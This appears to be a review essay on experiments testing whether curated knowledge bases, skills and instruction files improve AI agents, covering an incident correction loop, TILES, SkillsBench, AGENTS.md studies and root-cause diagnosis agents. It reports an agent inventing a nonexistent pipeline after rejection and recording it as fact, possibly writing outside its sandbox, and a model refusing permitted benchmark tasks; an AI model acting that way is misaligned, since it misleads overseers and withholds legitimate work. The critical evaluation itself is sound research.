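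The expert then explained that a team handling a changeover had run a deployment script meant for the Chinese environment in the European one. The script corrupted the stock settings in the Service Order Manager, so the availability check, though working correctly, reported that nothing was in stock. The expert said the invented entry was entirely wrong and had to be removed.

On the third attempt, the agent named the script, the two environments and the damaged settings, and explained how they led to the false backorders. It listed three missing safeguards: a check that a script matches its environment, approval by a second person, and health checks before and after deployment. It rated its confidence 4, and the expert accepted the answer. The cycle added seven entries and took 45 minutes, the longest of the nine.

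The sandbox gave limited protection against the invented pipeline. *CLAUDE.md* forbids agents from ever mixing sandbox material with the finished knowledge base, yet according to the appendix, the second attempt polluted the knowledge base. The agent may have written outside its sandbox, or the authors may be using "polluted" loosely. Either way, each retry reads the current drafts along with the finished entries, so the agent keeps reading a false draft until somebody removes it. If the expert had skimmed the second answer and approved it, the pipeline would have entered the knowledge base indistinguishable from the entries the expert had checked carefully.

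The paper's body tells parts of this differently.

| Point | Body of the paper | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Cause proposed in attempt 1 | A delay in synchronising stock data | A wrong match between markets and distribution points |
| Expert's reply to attempt 1 | The fault lay in the data, after a script ran in the wrong region | The agent was looking at the wrong layer |
| Confusion in attempt 2 | Warehouse identifiers with names of technology environments | Warehouse codes with a data replication technology |
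| Number of invented entries | Two | One in the account of attempt 2, two in the closing note |

The two accounts differ mainly in how the expert replied to the first attempt. In the body, the expert seems to have named the faulty script at once, which would mean the agent had the right explanation and invented a pipeline anyway, though the sentence could also be an aside that tells the reader the cause. In the appendix, the agent had only a hint and some questions, and read far too much into them. The first failure calls for a check that the agent has used the correction, while the second could be addressed by having the expert label each remark as known, suspected or merely asked.

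The appendix is probably closer to what happened, since it gives confidence scores and the expert's wording. The original log could settle the question. According to the paper, its repository contains the full retail knowledge base and the cycle logs. But the project's README, ea-toolkit's *Demand-Driven Context (DDC) Framework*, as reproduced on a mirror site, lists only a different synthetic example about healthcare claims, with about 40 entries and five logs.

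### Testing an agent on the incident that corrected it

Navakoti and Navakoti present the third attempt as the correction loop succeeding. It succeeded in that the final answer was right and the false entry was gone, but the expert had just told the agent the cause it named. The agent could have copied that answer without learning anything about diagnosing order systems.

The same goes for any later rerun of this incident. One of the seven new entries, "cross-compartment-deployment-error", contains the answer to incident 6, and its name describes the fault ("compartment" is the company's word for a regional environment). An agent that opens the entry will get incident 6 right every time, and the entry would be useful if another team ran a script in the wrong region. But a correct rerun would not show whether the agent could find a different configuration fault in a different system.

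The paper compares its method to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test first and then just enough code to pass it. Code can pass a single test by returning the expected output and doing nothing else, so programmers write more tests with different inputs. The correction loop has only one input, and the expert who grades the retry also supplied the expected output. Davis's session with MYCIN had the same weakness.

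The third attempt adds only a list of safeguards to the expert's explanation, as printed in the appendix. The agent may well have come up with these itself, but they are standard advice after any bad deployment, and a capable model could give them without a knowledge base once it knew what had gone wrong.

Step 3 of the method does produce better evidence. At the start of each cycle, the agent attempts a new incident using only the entries from earlier ones. If someone who didn't know the cycle number graded these first attempts against the true causes, the scores would show whether old corrections help with new incidents. The log format already has a field for the attempts, but the paper describes them only for cycles 1 and 6. The agent rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 both times, so it was no more confident with 27 entries than with an empty store. Cycle 6 was chosen to illustrate failure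 and may be unrepresentative, but it is the only evidence of this kind in the paper.

The paper also claims that knowledge gathered in this way is more efficient and accurate than documentation written in advance or context that software optimises automatically. Its worked example doesn't test that claim, because no other agent attempted the nine incidents with a different store.

Cycle 6 is better evidence about what can go wrong. It shows that an agent can respond to a rejection by inventing a component of the company's systems and recording it as fact, with no drop in its stated confidence. One case can't show how often this happens, which would take controlled experiments on retries. It also doesn't show that experts will reliably catch the error, because this expert seems to have known the cause all along, and in a live incident nobody knows it yet. A working engineer would probably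 notice a pipeline that doesn't exist, but a wrong explanation built entirely from real systems, like the one in the first attempt, would be much easier to believe.

### Larger samples from the same author

Navakoti later presented a longer series of 14 incidents at the workshop. The agent's confidence rose from 1.5 to 4.4 out of 5 over the series as expert answers were added to the store, but he gave no scoring rubric and no count of correct diagnoses. In cycle 6, a score of the same kind was 1 for a correct guess and 3 for two wrong answers. The score may rise only because the agent finds entries for more of the terms in an incident report, which could make it more accurate or just more confident.

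The audience pressed on this. One person had tried Navakoti's scanning tool, which reads past incidents and lists what the documentation lacks, and asked how anyone could know that its recommendations were enough. Navakoti answered that the full output was very detailed, at 100 to 150 lines per ticket, but that doesn't show the recommendations were enough. Another person asked what happens when a stored fact is wrong and the next ticket depends on it. Navakoti replied that a human reading the same document would make the same mistake, and the questioner objected that by then it is too late. Navakoti also said, when asked, that he had not used the method at scale.

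He did report some practical findings, without figures to back them. The documentation for the domains he tried averaged about 96,000 tokens per domain, and loading all of it into the context worked better than searching it through a graph of linked concepts. The agent did well with source code alone or documents alone, but had mixed results with both, because the two sometimes contradicted each other and it couldn't determine which was correct. He was trying to fix this with a rule that code takes precedence.

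*What 300 Incidents Taught Us About Agentic Context* (Navakoti, May 2026) describes a much larger set of 300 real incidents from a business domain with 12 teams and more than 80 services. The agent working on them could ask for any information it needed, and it made 1,847 requests, about six per incident. The information was available when the agent first asked 31% of the time, someone supplied it later 52% of the time, and it never became available the other 17%. The agent correctly resolved 89% of incidents with full context, 61% with partial context and 23% with minimal context.

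Navakoti's claim that the only variable was whether the context existed would be true if he had withheld context from incidents at random, but the post describes no such assignment. It also omits the sizes of the three groups and how answers were judged correct. Incidents with full context probably differ from the rest in other ways. Companies tend to document the systems that fail often, and engineers understand those faults best. Easy incidents also prompt fewer requests, so all of their requests are more likely to be met. Some of the gap between 89% and 23% must come from differences like these, and the post gives no way to estimate how much.

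These were past incidents, so the people who filled the gaps could also have known the causes. If an engineer knows that a connection pool ran out and then writes the missing database page, the page will probably mention connection pools, and the agent will find the cause there. If the people who supplied the 52% knew the causes, part of the 89% reflects how well the agent reads pages that point to the answer.

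When a fault recurs, a company wants the agent to read the answer from an earlier report. Navakoti reports that accuracy on recurring issues rose from 61% to 84% when the agent had reports of earlier incidents in a standard format. This comparison lacks the same details, but the claim is easier to accept because the agent only has to recognise a fault that somebody has already explained.

The agent's requests may be the most useful data in the post, because they don't depend on how anyone scored the answers. Of these requests, 34% were about how systems relate to one another, 22% about earlier incidents and 18% about the reasons behind decisions. The agent never asked for sprint plans, organisation charts or test strategies. In 12% of failures, the agent trusted a description that had been accurate six months earlier but was now outdated. Each entry now carries the date it was last checked,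 and the agent adds a warning when that date is more than 90 days old.

Navakoti also says that after about 150 incidents the agent settled into an order of investigation that nobody had programmed: the map of systems, recent incidents, the runbook (the written procedure for a known fault), then the owning team's reports. A senior engineer recognised it as his own routine. Navakoti interprets this as learning but describes no mechanism. Any learning would have to be stored in text that the agent rereads. A capable model might also follow this order from the first incident because it is sensible, and Navakoti doesn't compare early runs with late ones.

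The only direct comparison with another method appears in the README, which summarises a study of 50 real tickets and lists the manuscript as under review at *IEEE Software*. The agent's answers averaged 4.49 on a five-point scale with 24 curated entries and 3.20 with retrieval over 127 pages of documentation, a very large difference of 1.84 standard deviations.

The README doesn't identify who scored the answers, whether the scorers knew which method had produced them, or whether the 24 entries came from the same 50 tickets. If they did, the test repeats cycle 6 with a larger sample. According to the summary, the existing documentation fully covered only 20.2% of the information the agent needed, and 39.4% was missing from it or existed only in people's heads. Retrieval can't find undocumented information, so it was bound to do worse on those points however well it searched. The result suggests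 that asking an expert for missing facts helps. Testing whether the typed entries add anything would require adding the expert's unedited answers to the 127 pages and running the retrieval system again.

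## Experiments that compare agents with and without curated knowledge

The simplest way to measure what a knowledge base adds is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, grade both runs the same way, and compare the scores. Any difference should come from the added text, but it could still have little to do with knowledge. For instance, extra text tends to produce longer answers, which graders may prefer. Control tasks, whose prompts already contain everything the agent needs, help detect this. If the knowledge base raises scores on those tasks too, missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

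### TILES and the facts only one company has

Sriram and colleagues built TILES on this design. They work at Tessera Labs, whose agents help large firms understand and replace their business software. All 42 tasks concern one of its customers and cover seven kinds of work, such as reviewing ABAP code, matching fields between two systems and writing test data. Each task has a label for where an agent could find the answer: only inside the customer's systems, in public documentation, or in the prompt itself.

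Five models attempted every task five times in each of three configurations: with only the prompt, with 25 passages retrieved from the whole store, and inside the agent that searches one package and topic at a time. A rubric split each correct answer into separate claims, and the score was the weighted share of those claims that the model's answer got right. Three other models voted on the claims in open-ended answers, and ordinary software checked the structured answers.

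| Where the answer is | Tasks | Score without the store | Gain from retrieval (points) | Gain from the agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the customer's systems | 14 | about 23% | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| In public documentation | 17 | about 63% | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| In the prompt (control) | 11 | about 96% | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| All tasks | 42 | 58.3% | 28.9 | 26.6 |

(The 63% follows from the other averages.) The gain is largest where the model couldn't have known the answer, as one would expect if the store supplied missing facts. The private tasks make up a third of the benchmark and produce about three quarters of the total gain, so the overall figure of 28.9 points depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A company whose agents mostly need public SAP knowledge should expect a gain nearer 18 points.

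The control result is weak evidence against a grader that simply rewards longer answers, though Sriram and colleagues take it to rule one out. The models already scored about 96% on those tasks, so even a badly biased grader could have raised their scores by only about four points. The result does show that 25 unneeded passages did little harm on easy tasks.

Some of the private tasks also ask for something the store states outright. Three ask how fields in one of the customer's systems map to fields in another, and the store contains that mapping. On the suite that asks for predictions from tables of data, every model scored 100% with retrieval and between 33% and 50% without it. So the 64.3 points are mostly evidence that agents can find and apply a recorded fact. They leave open how well agents reason from the store to something it doesn't contain.

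Retrieval narrowed the gap between models. Claude Opus 4.8 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 22.2 points without the store and by 8.4 with retrieval. Every model closed between 62% and 74% of its distance to a perfect score, so Haiku, which started lowest, gained the most points. With the agent, the gap was still 20.2 points, mainly because Haiku refused two tasks in four of its five runs. Those refusals also account for the agent's loss on the control tasks.

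One suite covers data models for manufacturing and has no private tasks. On this suite, Opus, the strongest model, fell from 98.8% to 90.8% with retrieval, while the other four models improved. Sriram and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages distracted a model that could already answer correctly. That is plausible, but the suite has only six tasks and the drop equals about half of one task, so a single odd result could explain it.

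The agent's 26.6 points include gains from repairs to three tasks, on which it at first scored far below retrieval with every model. The MSEG task needed both a new route and a reorganised topic. The other two had no route, so the agent searched a default package and scored about 17% and 50%. With the right packages, it scored between 95% and 100%. The three repairs probably added four or five points to the agent's average. The MSEG fault was also awkward because the software had sent that task to a package of model-written analyses of the benchmark's own tasks. The researchers kept this package out of retrieval and then routed the agent away from it.

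Tessera Labs made the store, the agent, the tasks and the rubrics, so it had an interest in finding a large gain. As a precaution, it had different people write the store and the benchmark, and Athena Gao, the intern who wrote the rubrics and ran the experiments, had not worked on the store or the agent. But Gao knew the purpose of the study, and nobody outside the company can repeat the study because the tasks contain the customer's confidential data.

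### Skills for specialist work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested procedures more than facts. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and automated tests check the agent's output. Each task has a folder of skills. A skill must cover a whole class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a filename, number or output specific to the task. Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved. In an earlier release of the benchmark, the pass rate rose by almost as much, from 24.3% to 40.6%, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

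In one task, agents had to identify which river stations flooded, using streamflow data. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency, and included the exact function calls. With the skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time. The method is public, so it was probably in the models' training data, and the skill helped by specifying that method for this task.

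Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think training already covers the last two fields well.

An ordinary skill library would probably help less than the benchmark's skills did. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Even after this selection, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In several of these, the skill prescribed an elaborate method and the agent missed a simpler one that would have worked.

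Skills also widened the gap between models. The best and worst pairings were 35.5 points apart without skills and 47.2 apart with them. TILES found the opposite, which may be because a weak model can copy a field name out of a passage almost as well as a strong one, but even with a skill it still has to carry out the flood analysis itself.

Li and colleagues then had three agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill.

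| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none, but much of the loss had causes other than the lack of human curation. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In a Claude Code task, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had produced a solution.

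Bad content in the self-written skills caused some of the harm. One such skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and applied a thousandfold conversion, which the agent in the second session followed without checking. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. Ten days later, though, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

In the earlier release, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the set-up. The test also differs from how an organisation builds a library because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agent writes each skill for a task it has already seen and uses it immediately. The comparison does not set human writing against machine writing, because a model may have drafted some of the curated skills. People chose and checked these skills, but contributors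 took them from public repositories or their own experience, and the project ran its detector for machine-written text on the task instructions, not on the skills.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Repository instruction files have produced much smaller gains. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had committed such a file. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular repositories without instruction files. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with a model-written file and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

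The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. The model-written files lowered it by about 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 on SWE-bench Lite. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files beat the model-written ones by about four points, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The weakest agent, which used Qwen3-30B-Coder, gained 7.9 points from the developers' files, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.9.

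The files raised costs in every comparison. Model-written files made a task 20% to 23% more expensive on average, and the developers' files added about 19%. Agents generally followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. They also ran more tests and read more files, as instructed. This extra work added to the cost but seldom changed whether the final code passed. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview didn't find the relevant files any sooner.

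Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two newer models on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Each model worked with no file, with the whole AGENTS.md in its context, or with wiki pages it could open as needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs in those conditions, and GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect, so the results don't rule out a gain large enough to matter.

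The failures are more informative than the averages. Khatri looked at four attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Nothing in the instruction files would have prevented these mistakes, nor would an ordinary list of repository facts.

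One file did change how an agent worked. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in its context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar saving on a larger sample. They had Codex redo 124 small code changes from ten repositories, with and without an AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median running time by 28.6% and the median number of tokens the agent wrote by 16.6%.

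This result may be compatible with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, because the two teams counted different things. Most of an agent's tokens are text that it reads, and the median number of these rose slightly for Codex. Lulla and colleagues also chose changes of at most 100 lines and files that described the project's structure and conventions, which may favour quick work. They inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt but didn't test whether the code was correct, so some of the time saved could have come from less careful work.

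### Why the gains differ so much

Whether the agent already had the information explains most of the disagreement. A coding agent can read the repository, including its README, and an instruction file often repeats what is there. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by having a model write its instruction file as usual, then deleting the rest of the documentation before the agent started work. Once the model-written files were the only copy of the information, they raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files.

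On that reading, the results of TILES and the repository studies are consistent. Giving agents public knowledge should help less as models improve, because each generation learns more of it in training, but a customer's private facts should remain as useful.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested coding agents in repositories where all the existing code followed one pattern but the developers wanted new code to follow another. Without guidance, agents adopted the new pattern in none of 60 runs. With a written rule, they adopted it and produced working code in 59 of 60. With only a code example, they succeeded in 38 of 60. In a second experiment, a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md worked in all 60 runs.

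No agent could have inferred this preference from the code, so following it depended on having the rule. But 238 of the first experiment's 240 runs passed the hidden functional tests, with or without guidance. A study that counted only passing tests, as those by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri did, would have found no benefit. Much of what companies put in these files describes how they want something done, and code that doesn't follow these preferences still runs.

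Too much text can reduce the benefit of curated knowledge. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7. These groups contain different tasks, so length may not be the cause. According to the paper's appendix, the set-up also discarded older turns once a conversation passed 8,000 tokens, and long skills would do much less damage in today's larger context windows.

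*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) has more direct evidence on redundancy because it compared versions of the same skill. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, in each of eight open models. When the deleted rule was a duplicate, compliance fell by 0.12. A curator who removes a repeated entry may therefore lose some compliance, but less than by removing an entry that appears once.

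### Separating curation from retrieval

None of these results shows how much the experts' curation helps. In TILES, the retrieval configuration and the agent both search the same curated store, so the gain combines the benefit of having the company's information with the benefit of having it written up well. Sriram and colleagues acknowledge this and identify retrieval over uncurated documents as the missing comparison. In a fair test, the curated and uncurated versions would cover the same material, reach the agent in the same way and be about equally long.

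Comparisons with the open web don't isolate the effect of curation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), specialists graded answers to 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors. For completeness and supporting evidence, they rated Google's NotebookLM, which worked from a curated collection of papers, above commercial systems that searched the web. But the systems differed in more than their sources.

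*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) covers only one Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Its curated source is an archive of editor-approved answers written by experts. Nobody has updated the archive since 2013, so it often has nothing on current events, and comparing it with live web search partly compares old information with new. The two sources in Navakoti's 24-entry comparison also held different facts.

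Two studies gave the systems they compared the same material, but used software to organise it. *From Retrieval to Customer Context* (G, Bagal and Chellingi, 2026) compared three systems on 9,432 public comments about the coding tool Cursor. A single agent searching the comments scored 0.651 out of 1, a team of agents scored 0.710, and a system working from a graph in which software had already sorted the comments by theme scored 0.961. The researchers work for Enterpret, the company behind the graph, and they adjusted the scoring rubric after reading answers to 28 of the 30 questions. They call the result exploratory, and the graph's true advantage is probably smaller.

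*CellCanon* (2026), a system that predicts how cells respond to interventions, performed almost equally well with raw source text and with a model's compiled version of it. At identifying the genes whose activity changes, it scored 0.866 with the raw text and 0.859 with the compiled version. At predicting the direction of change, it scored 0.907 and 0.914, respectively. The two versions differed in length, and human experts reviewed neither.

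*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had the best control over the material, although agents wrote it. The agents used ACE or a similar system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, to build playbooks of lessons from their own practice. The researchers then tested the agents on three benchmarks with either the whole playbook or a version cut to at most 40% of its length.

| What the agent read | Average success (0–100) |
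|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 55.5 |
| Lessons the agent judged most useful | 53.8 |
| Lessons most similar to the task | 53.8 |
| Lessons picked at random | 53.9 |
| Lessons with a measured benefit | 61.6 |

The agents' judgement was no better than random choice. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, cites a similar result, in which random rules helped coding agents as much as curated ones. Experts may well choose better because they know things about the domain that the agents don't, but none of these experiments compared an expert's selection with a random one.

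To measure the benefit of a lesson, Pham and colleagues sorted each playbook into eight blocks of related lessons. In every practice run, they included each block with a probability of one half. A block's effect is the average success of runs with it minus the average success of runs without it. The other blocks vary at random, so their influence cancels out on average. They kept the blocks with a positive effect, starting with the largest.

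Selecting lessons helped only with ACE, which never removes lessons from its playbooks. The selected lessons scored 61.9, compared with 51.2 for the whole playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its notes after each batch of tasks, and cutting them made almost no difference (61.1 against 61.3). The method also needs many practice tasks with a clear score, which a company is more likely to have for software tests than for advice on its finance system.

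Reading a rule can fail to reveal that it is harmful. One of the harmful rules told the agent to always give a non-empty answer when it marked a task as complete, and the system had tagged it as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. But many tasks expect no answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with rules like this in its context, and on 37.5% without them. A human reviewer could easily have approved the rule too, because it sounds careful and does harm only on tasks it doesn't mention.

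## Experiments on diagnosing computer failures and patients

An agent can look up which SAP table holds stock data in a good knowledge base, but not why orders stopped this morning, because nobody has written an entry about that failure. To diagnose it, the agent has to gather partial evidence and choose between causes that would all produce the same symptom. Expert knowledge might improve that choice, or it might lead the agent to settle on a familiar cause too soon.

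Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. An online shop runs as microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Customers get errors when they use the cart. The cart program works, but a configuration fault has cut off the inventory program it depends on. Inventory reports no errors because it no longer receives requests. The best clue is in the cart's log, where lines about refused connections to inventory rise from 43 before the fault to 609 during it.

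### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Bi and colleagues score an agent only by the first component it names. If the fault is in inventory, an agent that lists cart first and inventory second gets no credit, although an engineer working down the list would soon find the fault. An agent that names inventory first gets full credit even if it gives the wrong cause, such as running out of memory.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) also requires the right type of fault, but for some scores it accepts the right answer anywhere in a list of three. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) checks whether the diagnosis names the exact mechanism, such as the particular setting somebody got wrong.

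Even then, someone has to decide how far back the explanation should go. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which their agent, ARGUS, reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't download its software image. That was true, but the image was missing because a clean-up rule in Amazon's image registry had deleted it, and the agent had no access to Amazon's records.

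A wrong diagnosis can still be useful. If a report names the cart service as the cause but quotes the refused connections, an engineer reading it may see the real fault at once. Checking the named cause against an answer key would miss this, so researchers have to ask the engineers whether the report helped.

### General agents against hand-designed investigations

Many research groups have built specialized agents for root cause analysis, in which software controls part of the investigation, such as which data the model reads first or when it must stop. Bi and colleagues compared five of these agents with three simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model. In the first, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote its own analysis programs. In the second, an agent ran whatever database queries it chose. The third was a single call to the model, without tools. A program first collected the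 measurements, log lines and calls that had changed around the time of the failure, and the model answered from those.

The 90 test cases came from eight public datasets. People had caused each failure deliberately, in an experiment, a competition or a drill, so the researchers had a known answer for scoring. They screened 542 cases and excluded those with contradictory labels, no visible evidence of the fault, or other problems. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent's first answer was right, for the simple set-ups and the three best published agents.

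| Agent | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9 | not run | 85.6 |
| Database agent | 68.5 | 71.1 | 78.9 |
| Single call | 60.4 | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| Flow-of-Action | 54.4 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| RCAgent | 54.4 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| RCA-Agent | 32.2 | 34.4 | 63.3 |

The paper's averages are 77.2% for Codex and 49.3% for RCAgent, but they cover different models because Codex didn't run on Haiku. On the two models that both used, RCAgent averages 52.2%, so Codex leads by 25 points. It leads Flow-of-Action, the best published agent, by about 21 points.

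Some of this gap has little to do with the design of the investigation. RCAgent ran out of steps and gave no answer in 19 of its 90 cases on DeepSeek. If it had got all of those right, it would have scored 71%, still well below Codex. RCA-Agent lost 16% of its working steps on Luna because its software discards very long outputs. Results on a weak model also vary a lot between runs. Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on Luna. The published agents ran only once, but all of them scored below Codex's worst run.

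The single call's result complicates the paper's explanation that models do best when they are free to choose what to look at. Fixed rules selected everything the model saw, yet the single call averaged 68% on the two shared models, which closes slightly more than half of the gap between Flow-of-Action and Codex. So a program can select the evidence without doing much harm if it selects broadly. In the shop case, the package held 136 items, including the log lines about refused connections.

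The published agents misdiagnosed that case because they looked too narrowly. Flow-of-Action picks from a set of standard operating procedures, which are written sequences of diagnostic steps. It chose a generic one with no step for reading logs and identified the cart as the cause after a few calls. mABC followed the failing requests from one program to the next and examined only the calls each program received. It also stopped at the cart, because the inventory program was no longer receiving calls.

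### What knowledge the agents had

The experiment didn't test whether expert knowledge hurts diagnosis, though its results could suggest that it does. Bi and colleagues wrote Flow-of-Action's twelve procedures in the style of the examples in the original paper, without input from the engineers who run the nine systems. In the original design, the alert also names the type of fault, which determines the procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away part of the answer, and Luna then chose the generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases.

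A poor match between procedure and fault doesn't fully explain the results, either. On one of the eight datasets, Flow-of-Action scored 72.2% and Codex 66.7%, even though on Luna Flow-of-Action used the generic procedure for 10 of that dataset's 12 cases.

The general agents were also given facts about the system. Every agent received an inventory of its components, and the case files recorded which programs call which and where each one runs. The comparison is therefore mainly about who controls the investigation when nobody has much expert knowledge of the system. Bi and colleagues say their results don't show that domain knowledge is useless, and they propose giving models procedures as optional guidance.

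A procedure suitable for this could look like those in *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for people who operate large data platforms. Each describes a recurring failure that operators have validated, with its symptoms, its root cause and an ordered list of steps. Each step states what to inspect, what to do and which result decides whether to continue. An agent could read such a procedure as an ordinary entry and abandon it when the results don't match, whereas Flow-of-Action's software doesn't let an agent abandon a procedure partway through.

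### A map of the system is not a diagnosis

Riddell and colleagues gave their models more structured knowledge. They built a knowledge graph of each of two microservice systems by hand, using the systems' architecture documents and configuration files. Each graph listed the programs, databases and machines, and labelled each connection, showing for example that one program sends data to another or runs on a particular machine. The models also received alerts drawn from the monitoring data. Six open models tried to diagnose 300 faults under various set-ups, in a total of 48,000 runs.

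The best model's first answer was right about both the location and the type of fault 31% of the time on the smaller system, which has 24 components, and 3.5% of the time on the larger one, which has 60. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 0.1%, respectively.

The models also had to give the path by which the fault had spread, and Riddell and colleagues checked whether that path existed in the graph. Llama 3.3, working step by step on the larger system, gave at least one real path among its three answers for 73% of the faults, but those answers included the right location and type for only 1.7%. The model had clearly used the graph, and its explanations were consistent with how the system was built, but they nearly always described the wrong fault. A reviewer who checked only whether every component and connection existed would have accepted most of them.

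All six models are far weaker than today's leading ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The experiment also has no run without the graph, so the scores don't rule out that the graph helped a great deal. The experiment does show that an agent can use a correct graph of a system and still fail to diagnose it.

### Runbooks and subsystem notes alongside live data

ARGUS is the closest to how a company might use a curated knowledge base during an incident. Senja and colleagues built it with an unnamed industrial partner that runs its programs on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. When an alert arrives, ARGUS adds up to three runbooks, up to three similar past incidents and any background notes on the affected subsystem to the model's context. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigates the live system through read-only tools and posts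 a report in the engineers' chat channel.

The researchers injected ten faults into a test system and ran ARGUS once on each. They report that it named the correct root cause every time. By their stricter rubric, the diagnosis was fully correct in eight cases and partly correct in two. An on-call engineer decided the final scores and marked down some reports that both researchers had rated fully correct. In one of these, ARGUS had identified the failing program but missed a reference to a configuration file.

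Three of the faults set off the same alert, which warns that too few copies of a program are running. In one, the software image didn't exist; in another, the program's health check always failed; and in the third, a command used a size suffix that its version of the tool doesn't accept. ARGUS told all three apart by reading the program's settings and recent events before proposing a cause. A store that linked this alert to a single past cause would have been wrong at least twice.

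There was no run without the stored knowledge, so the ten successes can't show what it added. Runbooks, past incidents and notes all contributed text in nine of the ten cases. In the other, a fault in the NATS messaging system, only a background note matched. It explained how NATS copies data, what a copying fault looks like and which commands help to find one. The engineers attributed the quality of the diagnosis to this note. One who had been at the company for three months said the report gave enough grounding to take the next step on an unfamiliar system. The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar NATS problems and two to five on routine ones. These are impressions from six people assessing their own company's tool, but it makes sense that written knowledge helps most when the reader doesn't know the system well.

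The recommended fixes were less reliable than the diagnoses. For the missing image, ARGUS suggested looking in Amazon's registry, although the image came from a different one. All six engineers said they relied on the diagnoses and questioned the fixes.

### When engineers reject the diagnosis but keep the evidence

Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, asked engineers directly how useful they found two systems for analysing test failures. Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, staff search through logs from several machines. One system used a single agent and the other used a team of specialised agents. Both used GPT-5.4, with instructions that included knowledge about Westermo's test logs. Six practitioners rated the systems' reports on two real failures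 and then discussed them.

The single agent's report got higher ratings for one failure, and the team's report got higher ratings for the other. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report, compared with 130 for the team, and cost about half as much.

The practitioners found the quoted log entries among the most valuable parts of the reports, because the entries gave them a place to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. A report with a rejected cause gets no credit under the scoring rule that Bi and colleagues use, even if its log entries are useful. However, wrong timestamps sometimes made the quoted entries hard to find.

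The practitioners also worried about plausible mistakes. One said that if the agent reports that something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". The engineer could keep overlooking it even after putting the report aside. Nobody had independently established the true cause of either failure, so the study can't show how often this happened or whether the diagnoses the practitioners rejected were wrong.

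### Diagnosing patients

Medicine has a great deal of expert-reviewed text that could be used to measure what curated knowledge adds. Two papers from 2026 report large gains from systems that, among other things, retrieve medical literature, but their main comparisons change several things at once and so don't isolate the effect of retrieval.

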